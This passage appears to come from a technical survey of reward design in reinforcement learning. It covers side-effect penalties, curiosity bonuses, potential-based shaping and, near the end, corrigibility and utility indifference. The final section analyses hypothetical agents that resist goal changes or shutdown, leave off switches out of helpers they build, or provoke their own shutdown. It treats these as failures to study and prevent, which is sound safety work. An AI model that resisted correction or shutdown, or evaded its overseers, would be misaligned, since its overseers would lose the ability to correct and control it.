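| The state if the agent had never acted | Rescued a vase from a conveyor belt for a reward, then put it back to break |
| The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Neither of these |

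If the penalty uses the starting state as its baseline, eating sushi counts as damage because it is irreversible. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, an agent that saves a vase from breaking is penalized at every step while the vase stays intact. A third baseline, what would happen if the agent did nothing at the current step, penalizes each change only once. But the agent then has to simulate the later effects of its actions, or it could put a vase on a conveyor belt and receive no penalty when the vase falls off.

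Relative reachability with the third baseline passed all three main tests, which also included pushing a box without wedging it in a corner. But the tests were tiny grids, and the researchers chose β using a score that counted the side effects, which a designer can't do without having already thought of them.

### Preserving the ability to do other things

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure impact by how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which can be random. The penalty for action a in state s is

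the sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|,

where Qᵢ is the return the agent could expect under Rᵢ, and "nothing" is the action of doing nothing. The agent trains on the task reward minus λ times this penalty, divided by a scale, which is usually the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, nothing).

Random goals help to protect a vase. The idea is that breaking things gets in the way of many goals at once, probably including the one the designer forgot to write down. In one grid task, five random reward functions were enough.

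The absolute value in the formula makes this a penalty rather than a hint. In a room where nothing moves by itself, doing nothing leaves the state unchanged, so without the absolute value, the scale and discounting, the penalty would just be the change in the agent's total ability to pursue the other goals. That is a difference of potentials, so the agent could recover whatever it lost by reducing its options if it later restored them. With the absolute value, the agent is penalized for both changes. Relative reachability penalizes lost options and gives no credit for new ones.

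Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five small grids. A version that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment got the best outcome on all five. A version that learned by trial and error passed four. It failed the one in which the agent could disable its off switch, because it compared only the immediate effects of each action. An earlier form of relative reachability, which used as its baseline what would have happened if the agent had never acted, passed three.

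### Penalties in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns its task reward for making or removing certain patterns, and damaging the fragile green patterns in its way does not affect that reward.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used AUP there with a single auxiliary reward function, which a neural network produced from random exploration. These are the results compared with the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

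| Task | Task reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Make patterns | Higher | 28% as many |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% as many |
| Make patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% as many |
| Make patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% as much | 39% as many |

On two of the tasks, the safety penalty seems to have helped the agents learn. A penalty can't increase the task reward that an optimal policy earns, but these agents were not optimal. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty also worked as a shaping reward. If so, a single signal was both changing the goal and helping the agents learn the task. The researchers tested the agents on the levels they had trained on, so the results may not carry over to new ones.

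Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes a less encouraging set of SafeLife experiments, which varied the strength of a side-effect penalty. It scored agents on pattern-making with

75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects.

An agent with a reward of 1 after 500 steps and a side-effect score of 0.5 would get 75 + 12.5 − 100 = −12.5. Every agent in the sweep scored below zero, which is worse than it would have scored by doing nothing.

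On pattern removal, the strength of the penalty made little difference up to about 0.35. Above that, the agents quickly stopped doing the task, and their side effects fell to near zero only at that point. No intermediate strength gave both good task performance and few side effects. On a navigation task, stronger penalties reduced the damage, but no agent reliably learned to walk through the robust yellow patterns instead of the fragile green ones.

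### Asking people which effects matter

General measures can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, but people can, so Saisubramanian and colleagues have the agent learn a penalty from feedback. In their example, a robot pushes a box across a rug and dirties the rug because its model leaves the rug out. The robot collects feedback, fits a model that predicts the penalty in situations it hasn't seen, and plans again. It still puts the task first, but it can give up a limited amount of task reward to reduce the penalty. The penalty stays separate from the task reward, so a mistake in one doesn't corrupt the other.

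They compared several kinds of feedback in simulations of box-pushing and driving:

- Corrections, where a person stops the robot and names a better action, needed the fewest examples, but somebody has to watch the robot all the time.
- Approving or rejecting randomly chosen actions greatly reduced the harm after 500 examples if the person rejected every harmful action. A lenient person, who rejected only the serious ones, taught the robot nothing about the mild ones.
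- Demonstrations didn't always help, even when there were more of them, because they contain no information about places the person never went.

The method is for harms that are undesirable but not dangerous. Because the task takes priority, the robot will dirty the rug whenever avoiding it would set back the task by more than the slack allows, which would be unacceptable if there were a child on the rug. The paper also considers changing the environment instead of the agent, such as having the owner roll up the rug, which solves the problem without changing the robot's goal.

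### Rewards for the welfare of others

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, define a harmful side effect as one that leaves other people worse off. Their agent gets an extra reward when it finishes, based on how well the next people to use the place can expect to do. On its last step it receives

α₁ × its own reward + γα₂ × the expected value of the final state to others.

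The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent's own reward and other people's prospects count. The resulting reward is meant to affect the agent's choices, unlike a potential, which must be zero at the end of an episode.

In a simulated kitchen, an agent without the extra reward left the fridge open and ruined the next cook's ingredients. The considerate agent took one more step to close it. When the next cook had a peanut allergy, the considerate agent took two steps to disinfect the kitchen. An agent whose extra reward depended only on its own ability to do future tasks took one step to clean up, which did not help the cook with the allergy.

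The reward can also lead the agent to help people, which a penalty for change would discourage. When the next cook wanted to bake cookies, the agent turned on the oven and saved them two steps. But more caring isn't always better. In a game about making boxes, an agent with a small α₂ returned a shared key and lost almost no reward by doing so. With a larger α₂, it carried materials for the next player and lost more reward than that player gained, so the average reward of the two fell.

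Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also use a version that lowers the agent's reward when it leaves others worse off than they were at the start, but gives no credit when it leaves them better off. This suits a designer who wants a robot to be considerate without taking it upon itself to help, for example by rearranging the kitchen.

The agent may have a reason never to finish, because the consequences for others count in its reward only when it finishes. If it has made a mess that counts as −20 for the next cook and waiting has no penalty, it does best to wait forever. The paper proves that this can't happen if there is no discount, every step has a negative reward and some policy always finishes. The agent may also be wrong about what people want, and there is no obvious way to put different people's gains and losses on the same scale.

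### When doing nothing is the best policy

A strong enough penalty can make doing nothing the agent's best option, and this has happened in several experiments. In Turner and colleagues' grids, no auxiliary goal is attainable once the episode ends, so reaching the target has a scaled penalty of 1. With a task reward of 1 and a penalty weight of λ, finishing is worth 1 − λ, so an agent with λ above 1 never finishes. In SafeLife, the AUP agent stopped moving when the penalty was set high.

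This objection is serious for penalties on change in general, but much weaker for penalties on particular harms. Suppose the vase robot can also stand still and earn 0. The slow route earns 9 however large the penalty for a broken vase, so standing still is never best unless the penalty also applies to the slow route.

A general measure might do that. Say the fast route has an impact of 0.5, and the slow route has an impact of 0.1 because the robot nudges a chair. The slow route then beats the fast one if β is above 2.5 and beats standing still if β is below 90, so any value in between works. But if the measure gives the slow route an impact of 0.45, β has to be above 20 to rule out the fast route and below 20 to rule out standing still, so no value works. This may be what happened on the pattern-removal task, where safety improved only after the agents had given up. In such a case, tuning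 β won't help, and the agent needs a measure that better separates harm from harmless change.

Constraints avoid the problem as long as some useful policy stays within the limit, as the slow route does. A limit of zero is riskier. If even the slow route had a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the vase, a robot with that limit would have to stand still, as would a robot that put safety strictly first. A slack on the task limits how much task reward the robot can give up. This rules out standing still, but it also limits how much the robot will do to prevent harm.

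If every way of doing a task causes more harm than the task is worth, the owner should want the robot to do nothing. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a strong penalty and reducing it until the agent does something useful, so that early mistakes are on the side of caution. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, automate the adjustment. Their method raises the penalty after a bad outcome and lowers it after good ones, to keep the rate of bad outcomes at a chosen target. They prove that above some penalty strength the agent always takes its default action, and the guarantee relies on that default being safe.

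But doing nothing isn't always safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where inaction at any point leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car adds no harm compared with a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for it. Following the road would be a better default, but they note that such defaults are hard to define without knowing the task.

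## Should curiosity remain once the agent has learned?

A curiosity bonus encourages an agent to try things, the opposite of what a safety penalty does. Designers add these bonuses when task reward is rare, so that the agent is rewarded for novelty, surprise or learning even when it makes no progress on the task.

An agent normally explores to learn how to earn the task reward. Once the agent has nothing useful left to learn, an exploration bonus should therefore stop affecting it, but several popular bonuses keep affecting it long after that.

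### Counts, surprises and information

Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compare several kinds of bonus, including these three:

- A count-based bonus rewards the agent for doing what it has rarely done. A simple version is η/N, where N is how often the agent has taken this action in this state and η sets the size of the bonus. The tenth try earns a tenth as much as the first.
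- A prediction-error bonus rewards surprise. The agent trains a model to predict what will happen next, and the bonus is larger the further the prediction is from what happens.
- An information-gain bonus rewards learning. The agent keeps a probability for each way the environment might work, and the bonus measures how much an observation reduces its uncertainty.

In a small, predictable environment, all three bonuses fade with experience, but randomness can keep the prediction error high forever. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Burda and colleagues put a television showing random images into a simulated maze. An agent with a prediction-error bonus can get stuck in front of the television because it can never predict the next image. A programmer training an agent to play Pokémon had the same problem with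 the game's bushes.

Suppose a television shows one of two pictures with equal probability, and the agent starts with no idea how often each appears. Its guesses will be wrong half the time however long it watches, so the prediction-error bonus never falls. The first picture gives the agent about 0.28 bits of information about the odds. After 100 pictures, split evenly, the next one gives only about 0.007 bits.

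Caron and colleagues prove that if the environment follows fixed rules and the agent's initial beliefs don't rule out the truth, the information gain tends to zero as data accumulate, and the agent's values tend to those for the task reward alone. They don't give a single rate for this, because complicated environments take longer to learn. Computing exact information gain for neural networks takes a lot of computation, so a common approximation trains several models and measures how much they disagree. Once all the models have learned that the television is random, watching it gives almost no curiosity reward.

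Each kind of bonus can still reward the wrong thing. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) point out in *BAMDP Shaping* that an agent with a count-based bonus would keep earning it by watching a television with endless new channels, and that an information-gain bonus can distract an agent in an environment full of irrelevant facts. The opposite signal, a penalty for surprise, can keep a car away from erratic drivers, but in a safe environment it has led agents to stare at a blank wall.

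### Learning as a decision problem

Lidayan and colleagues explain when a bonus helps by working out what an ideal learner would do. They treat learning as a decision process whose state includes the agent's physical situation and everything it has seen, done and earned so far. A policy for this larger process is a learning algorithm. The best one has the highest expected return across the environments the agent might face, including the rewards it earns while still learning.

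In one example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed, where each bite gives a reward of 21. A nearby bush has a 10% chance of holding food worth 150 a bite, and otherwise holds nothing. Moving between the plants gives a reward of −5, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. Eating the weed forever is worth 21/0.05 = 420. Crossing to the bush, taking one bite, and going back if there is no food is worth about 600, so the ideal caterpillar checks the bush.

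The agent would not check if it cared less about the future. At γ = 0.5, staying is worth 42 and checking about 14. An ideal learner may therefore never learn the best policy, because finding out would lose more discounted reward than the knowledge would bring.

Many standard algorithms would keep the caterpillar on the weed even at γ = 0.95, because they look for the policy that seems best on current beliefs, as if those beliefs would never change. The caterpillar expects an average of 15 a bite from the bush, so crossing and staying there seems to be worth 280, less than the 420 from staying on the weed. This calculation ignores the fact that the caterpillar could leave if the bush turned out to be empty.

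Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a situation into two parts. The value of opportunity is what an ideal learner could expect from its physical position with only its initial beliefs. The value of information is how much that expectation changes because of what it has learned since. On the weed, the value of opportunity is about 600. If the caterpillar knew that the bush was full, it could expect 2,845, so the value of information would be 2,245. If it knew that the bush was empty, it could expect only 420, so the value of information would be −180. Learning that the bush is empty lowers what the caterpillar can expect, but saves it a wasted trip. Weighted by their probabilities, the two discoveries have an average value of about +62.

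A bonus guides an agent well when it tracks the value of opportunity or the value of information. Rewards for being near the goal are proxies for the first, and rewards for novelty are proxies for the second. The agent's prediction error is large when it watches the television, but nothing it sees there helps it earn more reward, so the information has no value.

### Potentials over everything the agent has seen

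A potential usually scores the agent's current state. Lidayan and colleagues let it score the whole history h, so that the added reward at time t is

F = γΦ(hₜ) − Φ(hₜ₋₁).

The terms cancel as they do for states, so every learning algorithm's expected return falls by the same amount, Φ(h₀). Lidayan and colleagues prove that an added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best learning algorithm for any range of possible environments if and only if the reward has this form.

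Hiding the added reward from an agent protects the way it explores as well as the policy it ends up with. This method applies most directly to meta-learning, where an outer program trains an agent to be a good learner. The outer program receives the added reward, while the agent sees only the real rewards.

Their test used two slot-machine arms. One arm, chosen at random, pays out with a probability of 0.9 and the other with a probability of 0.1, and the agent has ten pulls. Without a bonus, the outer program at first produced agents that switched arms too much, and only gradually produced better ones. The researchers therefore counted how often an agent had pulled the first arm that paid out. They used this count as the potential for a bonus, which led to good agents sooner and did not stop the program from reaching the best strategy.

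When used as a plain bonus, the same count produced agents that never reached the best strategy. If the bad arm happens to give a reward first, the plain bonus makes it optimal to keep pulling that arm regardless of later rewards, even though each pull loses 0.8 of expected task reward.

### Potentials that can only rise

In ordinary training there is no outer program, and the agent itself receives the bonus while it searches for a good policy. A history potential may still distort the result in this case. For example, if Φ is the latest prediction error, Φ rises whenever the agent turns to the television and falls when the agent looks away.

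Lidayan and colleagues prove a second theorem for potentials that never decrease and have an upper limit, such as the number of different rooms the agent has ever entered. Over an episode of N steps, the added rewards total γᴺΦ(end) − Φ(start). For policies that start from the same history, only the first term can differ. Since Φ has an upper limit, for any amount ε there is a time after which Φ rises by less than ε in total. From then on, a policy that is best under the shaped reward earns a return on the task within ε of the best possible.

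The potential carries over from one episode to the next because the agent keeps what it has learned. It therefore doesn't follow Grześ's rule that the potential must return to zero at the end of each episode. The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length, so when one ends early, the designer has to add the shaping rewards for the missing steps all at once.

In one test, an agent faced 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10 per pull. The potential was the number of different levers it had tried, and γ was 0.9. Trying a new lever immediately earned 0.9 more than repeating an old one, but lower shaping rewards later cancelled the gain, as with any potential. The agent tried more levers than it did without a bonus, and still learned to pull the right one every time.

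The researchers compared this with an entropy bonus, which rewards varied behaviour. The bonus was ten times the entropy of the agent's last ten pulls. Always pulling the right lever earns 10 a step and no bonus. Pulling another lever once every ten steps lowers the task reward to 9 a step but adds a bonus of about 3.25 (using natural logarithms), so the total is higher. The agent kept switching between the right lever and others, which lowered its task reward.

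They also used Mountain Car, the task of rocking a car out of a valley at −1 per step. Here are the three signals they tried, all based on how far the car was from the bottom:

| Signal | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain bonus for current distance | Went further early on, then learned to avoid the goal |
| Potential equal to current distance | Kept the best policy but didn't help learning |
| Potential equal to the furthest distance so far, smoothed | Reached the goal sooner and kept the best policy |

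The plain bonus was four times the distance, so it outweighed the −1 per step whenever the car was more than 0.25 from the bottom. Reaching the goal would have ended that bonus. The second signal probably failed because the car has to roll back to build up speed, and the shaping reward was negative each time it did. The third signal used the record distance, which can't fall, so it didn't penalize rolling back.

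Lidayan and colleagues tested the noisy television in a row of eight positions, with the television near the start and the reward at the far end. When the prediction-error bonus was strong enough to average 1 per step of watching, the agent reliably learned to watch television. They then replaced the bonus with two potentials. One gave higher scores to unfamiliar positions, and the other was the best accuracy the agent's predictions had reached so far on a fixed set of steps. With these potentials, the agent found the reward sooner than without any bonus and did not settle in front of the television.

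The researchers set the familiarity scores by hand, and those scores happened to be highest in the half of the row that contained the reward. The demonstration is therefore better evidence that the television stops being a trap than that the agent will explore well elsewhere.

### Making the agent pay the bonus back

Forbes and colleagues wanted a method that works with nearly any existing bonus and needs no hand-made potential. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, introduced one called PBIM. The agent receives its bonus as usual on every step except the last, when it has to pay everything back. With an episode of N steps and bonuses F₀, F₁ and so on, the last added reward is

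−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ).

Dividing by powers of γ makes up for the discounting. In a three-step episode with γ = 0.9 and a bonus of 1 on each of the first two steps, the agent loses about 2.35 on the third step. Discounted to the start, that loss is 1.9, the same as the discounted value of the two bonuses. The bonuses and the loss therefore cancel in every episode, whatever the agent does.

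The later *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* generalises this to generalised reward matching (GRM), which lets the designer choose when to cancel each bonus by subtracting it from a later reward. If the delay is D steps, the added reward is Fₜ − Fₜ₋D/γᴰ, and the last step cancels any remaining bonuses. PBIM is the case where D is as long as the episode. Forbes and colleagues prove that every potential-based reward that meets their condition for preserving the best policies can be written in GRM form.

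Both methods assume that a bonus depends only on what the agent has done so far. This is true of bonuses based on counts and prediction errors, but not of most empowerment bonuses, which reward an agent for having more control over its future. Lidayan and colleagues object that taking back the full bonus treats the agent's knowledge as worthless once the episode ends, although it will help in the next one.

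Forbes and colleagues tested the methods on a small grid puzzle in which the agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal worth 1. The bonus was 0.025 divided by the number of visits to the current state in that episode, and γ was 0.995. An agent beside the goal loses only 0.005 by waiting a step. If this is its first visit to that square, waiting earns a bonus of 0.0125, and waiting still gains more than it loses through the third visit. The counts restart every episode, so the incentive to wait does not disappear with training.

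| Training reward | Training steps until performance settled | Steps per episode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | Never | 635 |
| With the plain bonus | 6.1 million | 62 |
| PBIM | 1.3 million | 51 |
| GRM, repaying after 10 steps | 1.2 million | 38 |
| GRM, repaying after 1 step | 1.7 million | 38 |

The methods in the last three rows subtract the average bonus so that the agent doesn't learn to associate the ends of episodes with large penalties. Without this adjustment, the PBIM agent never learned the task. Even with it, the PBIM agent took longer routes than the GRM agents after 10 million steps, although all three have the same optimal policies in theory.

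The delay controls how soon an agent can discover that the bonus is ultimately worthless. With a one-step delay, the agent may find out before the bonus has led it anywhere useful, while a very long delay may mean it finds out too late.

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, agents did very badly when the bonus was cancelled only after a long delay. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a discount of 0.99 for the bonus and episodes of up to 4,500 steps. In an episode of that length, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first step takes a penalty of roughly 10¹⁹ on the last. The PBIM agents learned to stand still and never scored a point. GRM worked best with a delay of one step, but its agents still scored significantly less than an agent with the ordinary bonus.

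### Fading the bonus or limiting it

A simpler approach is to reduce the bonus to zero during training, as PIES does with advice. Forbes and colleagues tried this in the same game, with the bonus reaching zero halfway through training. The agent did well at first, but its score fell quickly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. Apparently the agent couldn't learn enough from the remaining reward alone, even though it was the right one.

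A fixed schedule sets the size of the bonus in advance, regardless of whether the agent will still need it. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong et al., 2022) introduces EIPO, which maximises task reward plus bonus under the constraint that the agent must earn as much task reward as the best policy trained on task reward alone. That figure isn't known in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy without the bonus and compares the two. If the policy trained with the bonus earns less task reward, EIPO gives task reward more weight, and if it earns more, EIPO gives more weight to the bonus.

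EIPO reverses the constraint in an ordinary bonus. Caron and colleagues describe a bonus of fixed strength as a way of maximising task reward while requiring a minimum amount of exploration, and that requirement remains after the agent has learned the task. EIPO's constraint would allow only policies that are optimal for the task if it were solved exactly. In practice both policies are imperfect, and Forbes and colleagues note that the method is not guaranteed to preserve the best policies and needs extra networks and settings.

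ADOPS, their own later method, leaves the bonus in place and corrects it only when it would change the agent's mind. The agent keeps separate estimates of future task reward and future bonuses. Suppose its current policy is worth 10 in task reward and 4 in bonuses, 14 in total. ADOPS would treat three possible actions as follows:

| Task reward | Bonuses | Total before correction | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
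| 8 | 5 | 13 | None, because the action is worse for the task and still looks worse |
| 8 | 7 | 15 | Lower the bonus until the total is just below 14 |
| 11 | 1 | 12 | Raise the bonus by 2, so that the total is 14 |

ADOPS doesn't need episodes to end, and it works with bonuses that depend on later actions. It can also keep bonuses that no potential function could reproduce, because it lets the total bonus depend on what the agent does. But its proof assumes accurate estimates and a training method that settles only on policies that no change to a single action would clearly improve. Estimates are poor early in training, so Forbes and colleagues also tested a version that phases in the corrections.

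| Method | What happens to the bonus | Score in Montezuma's Revenge compared with the ordinary bonus |
|---|---|---|
| PBIM | The agent repays it at the end | No points, with one run per version |
| GRM | The agent repays it after a delay | Lower |
| PIES | It fades to zero | Lower, but just short of statistical significance |
| ADOPS | Corrections stop it from overruling the task | Higher, but clearly so only when phased in |

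This result comes from one game with one kind of bonus, and the repayment methods did well on the grid puzzle. But it suggests that in a hard enough task, an agent may need its bonus for as long as anyone is likely to train it.

### Why a designer might leave the bonus in

So far the aim has been an agent that ends up maximising only the designer's reward. Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg (2010) questioned that aim in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. They argued that an agent with limited abilities may earn more of the designer's reward if it pursues a slightly different goal.

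They call the search for the best such reward the optimal reward problem. The designer has a particular learning agent, a range of environments it might face, and a set of candidate rewards. For each candidate r, let the agent live and learn with r in those environments, and score its whole lifetime on the designer's own reward R. The optimal reward is

r* = the candidate r with the highest average return under R.

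If R is one of the candidates, r* can't do worse than R. Whether it does better depends on the agent as well as the environments.

A permanent curiosity bonus can help a caterpillar that ignores its own ability to learn. With only the designer's reward, it stays on the weed and earns 420. With a permanent bonus of 8 for every bite at the bush, it expects 15 + 8 = 23 a bite there, so it crosses because crossing and staying seems to be worth 432. If the bush is empty, staying is worth 8/0.05 = 160 and going back is worth 394, so it goes back. Its average return on the designer's reward rises from 420 to about 600, the same as the ideal learner's. Any bonus between about 7.4 and 19.7 works, but a larger one would keep the caterpillar at an empty bush forever.

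No potential could have done this. Suppose Φ jumps from 0 to c when the caterpillar first bites at the bush. The bite adds 0.95c and every later step subtracts 0.05c, so the discounted total over the caterpillar's future is exactly zero. This caterpillar plans over its whole future, so it would count both the gain and the later losses and stay where it was. Potentials help agents that learn from one reward at a time and haven't yet worked out the total, but not an agent that adds everything up correctly from a wrong assumption.

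Singh and colleagues tested the idea on a 6-by-6 grid with two boxes that could contain food. The designer scored agents by how often they ate. In one version, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes held no food for the first 10,000, so an agent rewarded only for eating had nothing to learn from in that half. The best reward they found was also given for opening boxes. Agents with this reward practised opening the boxes while they were empty, and could use the skill as soon as the food appeared.

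In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) gave some agents one of two curiosity bonuses at a fixed strength. Neither bonus was potential-based. In one task, the agent has to find an invisible path across a grid, and a wrong step sends it back to the start. When each wrong step also carried a penalty of 1/128, agents without a bonus never succeeded, whatever kind of neural network they used. The penalty doesn't change the best policy, but these agents learned from it to stop trying. With either bonus, agents with the two best kinds of network succeeded 55% to 59% of the time.

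The same bonuses could also hurt performance. When the task rewarded each step of progress along the path, one of those networks succeeded 75% of the time without a bonus, 61% with the bonus given at every step, and 78% with the bonus given only on first visits. An agent with no memory gained nothing from either bonus, because it couldn't remember the path after finding it.

### More capable agents and changing worlds

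The argument for training on a reward other than R weakens as the agent improves. By definition, an ideal learner trained on R earns as much expected task reward as any learner can, so adding a bonus is at best harmless. Sorg, Singh and Lewis put the same idea in the title of another 2010 paper, *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*.

A bonus that helps a weak agent can make a strong one do worse at the task. Suppose a caterpillar with the bonus of 8 meets a new kind of bush with food worth 15 a bite. The bonus raises this to 23, so the caterpillar stays there and earns 300 in task reward instead of the 394 it would earn by going back to the weed. An ideal learner with the same bonus would also stay, but without the bonus it would go back. Lidayan and colleagues expect more powerful algorithms to become better at finding behaviour that earns the bonus but lowers task reward. A designer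 who chose a reward to make up for an agent's weaknesses should therefore choose the reward again whenever the agent improves.

A changing world strengthens the case for curiosity, because old knowledge goes out of date. An ideal learner would then keep exploring for the sake of the task reward alone, with no bonus at all. For a limited agent, most of the methods above have trouble with change:

- An information-gain bonus fades as the agent becomes certain. If its model assumes that the rules never change, it may have little reason to look again after they do.
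- A potential that can only rise eventually reaches its limit. Lidayan and colleagues suggest replacing the set of predictions that it scores from time to time, but each set has to stay fixed for long enough for the potential to settle.
- ADOPS relies on the agent's current estimates. If a bush was empty last time, ADOPS would probably cancel any bonus large enough to send the agent back to check.

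Some older bonuses suit a changing world better because they reward actions that the agent hasn't taken recently. How often the agent should check depends on how the world changes. Ignoring discounting, a trip to an empty bush and back takes three steps and leaves the caterpillar 73 worse off than if it had kept eating the weed. If bushes never refill, a caterpillar that stays curious takes this loss on every trip. If the bush has a 10% chance of having refilled since the last visit, the trip is worthwhile on average as long as a full bush lasts for at least six bites.

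## How can a goal be open to change without the agent steering the change?

A designer who finds a mistake in an agent's goal will want to replace the goal, and an agent that can predict the replacement can try to influence it. Suppose a warehouse robot expects a reward of 10 from sorting parcels for the rest of the day, but the designer may switch it to cleaning floors, which would bring a reward of only 2. A robot that maximizes its total reward does better by preventing the switch. If cleaning brought a reward of 15, the robot would do better by hastening the switch. If the designer were still choosing between two new jobs, the robot would gain by steering the designer towards the one with more reward.

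Some agents judge the future by their present goal rather than by the reward they will receive later. A parcel-sorting robot of this kind would resist being switched to cleaning, even if cleaning earned more reward, because fewer parcels would get sorted. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue in *Corrigibility* that almost any goal gives an agent a motive to resist having that goal changed, even if the agent knows that its designers meant to give it a different one. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction.

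They also reject two obvious remedies. A penalty for deceiving people leaves the agent with a reason to look for forms of deception that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare adding the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. Making the agent uncertain about its goal, so that it treats feedback as evidence, doesn't help if the designers made a mistake in how it interprets evidence. An agent built to maximise people's inner satisfaction might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

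### Compensating the agent for the change

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against humanity. The AI would normally deal with the explosives first, but if it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would have no reason to do so. Armstrong proposes adding a correction to the AI's utility that makes the two outcomes of an event equally good in expectation. The designer can do this without understanding the rest of the AI's goals.

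Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, apply the idea to a change of reward function. When the change happens, the agent receives a one-off compensation of

C = the return it could have expected under the old reward − the return it expects under the new one.

For the warehouse robot, C is 10 − 2 = 8. Other amounts give it a reason to interfere:

| Compensation | Total if the designer switches the goal | Total if not | What the robot would do |
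|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | Give up anything less than 8 to prevent the switch |
| 8 | 10 | 10 | Give up nothing either way |
| 12 | 14 | 10 | Give up anything less than 4 to bring about the switch |

Too much compensation can be as dangerous as too little. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that wants to be shut down, but can't reach its own off switch, might do harm on purpose to get people to press it.

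The designer can't fix the compensation in advance either. If a new conveyor belt raises the value of sorting from 10 to 16, a compensation of 8 brings the total after a switch to only 10, so the robot again has a reason to resist. The compensation would now have to be 14. The formula therefore uses the agent's expectations at the moment of the change.

Compensation also stops an agent from sacrificing its present goal to prepare for its next one. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a robot that gives out wristbands at a concert to people old enough to drink, and later works at the bar. At the door, it loses 1 if it asks for identification or if one of the rare human checks finds a mistake. At the bar, it earns 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. If it maximises the sum of these rewards, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks.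 This earns about 0.99 per person, compared with about 0.50 for giving wristbands only to people who look old enough. If it is compensated when it moves to the bar, the extra drinks no longer add to its total, so it gives wristbands only to those who look old enough.

### How indifference fails

Soares and colleagues studied the simplest kind of correction, a button that shuts the agent down. They set out five requirements, which Nayebi (2026) still uses as a definition of corrigibility:

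1. The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause anyone else to press it.
4. Any new agents it builds also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

An agent with the right compensation does shut down when told to, and it won't give up any of its normal goal just to change the chance of a shutdown. But it fails the fourth requirement completely. Suppose the warehouse robot is building a helper, and leaving out the helper's off switch would save it 0.1. A helper that keeps running during a shutdown is a disaster by the standards of the shutdown goal, so the value of a shutdown falls from 2 to −98:

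| Helper | Normal operation | Shutdown before compensation | Compensation | Shutdown after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an off switch | 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Without an off switch | 10.1 | −98 | 108.1 | 10.1 |

The compensation grows to offset the harm from the disaster, so the robot leaves out the off switch to save 0.1. Soares and colleagues prove that it would do this no matter how small the saving or how large the harm.

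The second failure concerns bad luck. Suppose an agent's normal goal is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so the agent expects 5 if it just watches. But it could build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, when the normal goal is worth 10. The compensation is based on that figure, so the agent also gets 10 after tails. It therefore builds the arm, which breaks the third requirement. An agent that couldn't reach the button might commit itself to doing something destructive after every disappointment, so that people would shut it down.

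Soares and colleagues thought this second problem might be fixable by basing the compensation on what would have happened without the press, rather than on the cases in which no press occurs. They were less hopeful about the helper, because the method works by covering any loss from a shutdown.

The point at which the agent calculates what it has lost also matters. Suppose a robot expects a value of 10 if it stays out of a room with a shutdown button in it, but only 4 once it is inside. If compensation raises the value of being shut down to 4, the robot is indifferent to the button while it is in the room, but it still has a reason to stay out. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) found this problem in a simple version of the method and suggested basing the compensation on what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown.

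Finally, an agent that can rewrite itself may delete the compensation. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that deleting it doesn't change the agent's expected reward. They suggest making the compensation very slightly larger than needed, so that the agent has a small reason to keep it.

### Why some learners ignore interruptions

Some learning algorithms need no compensation because they never learn that people interrupt them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can either sort boxes in a warehouse or do the more important job of going outside to carry boxes in. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. The designer's reward is correct, but the robot may learn from the interruptions to stay indoors.

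In a simplified version, the robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting and 1 for carrying in a box, and each trip is an episode with no discount. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a forced change in the robot's own action. On half of its trips out, the robot must take the action "go back in" just after leaving, which earns 0.

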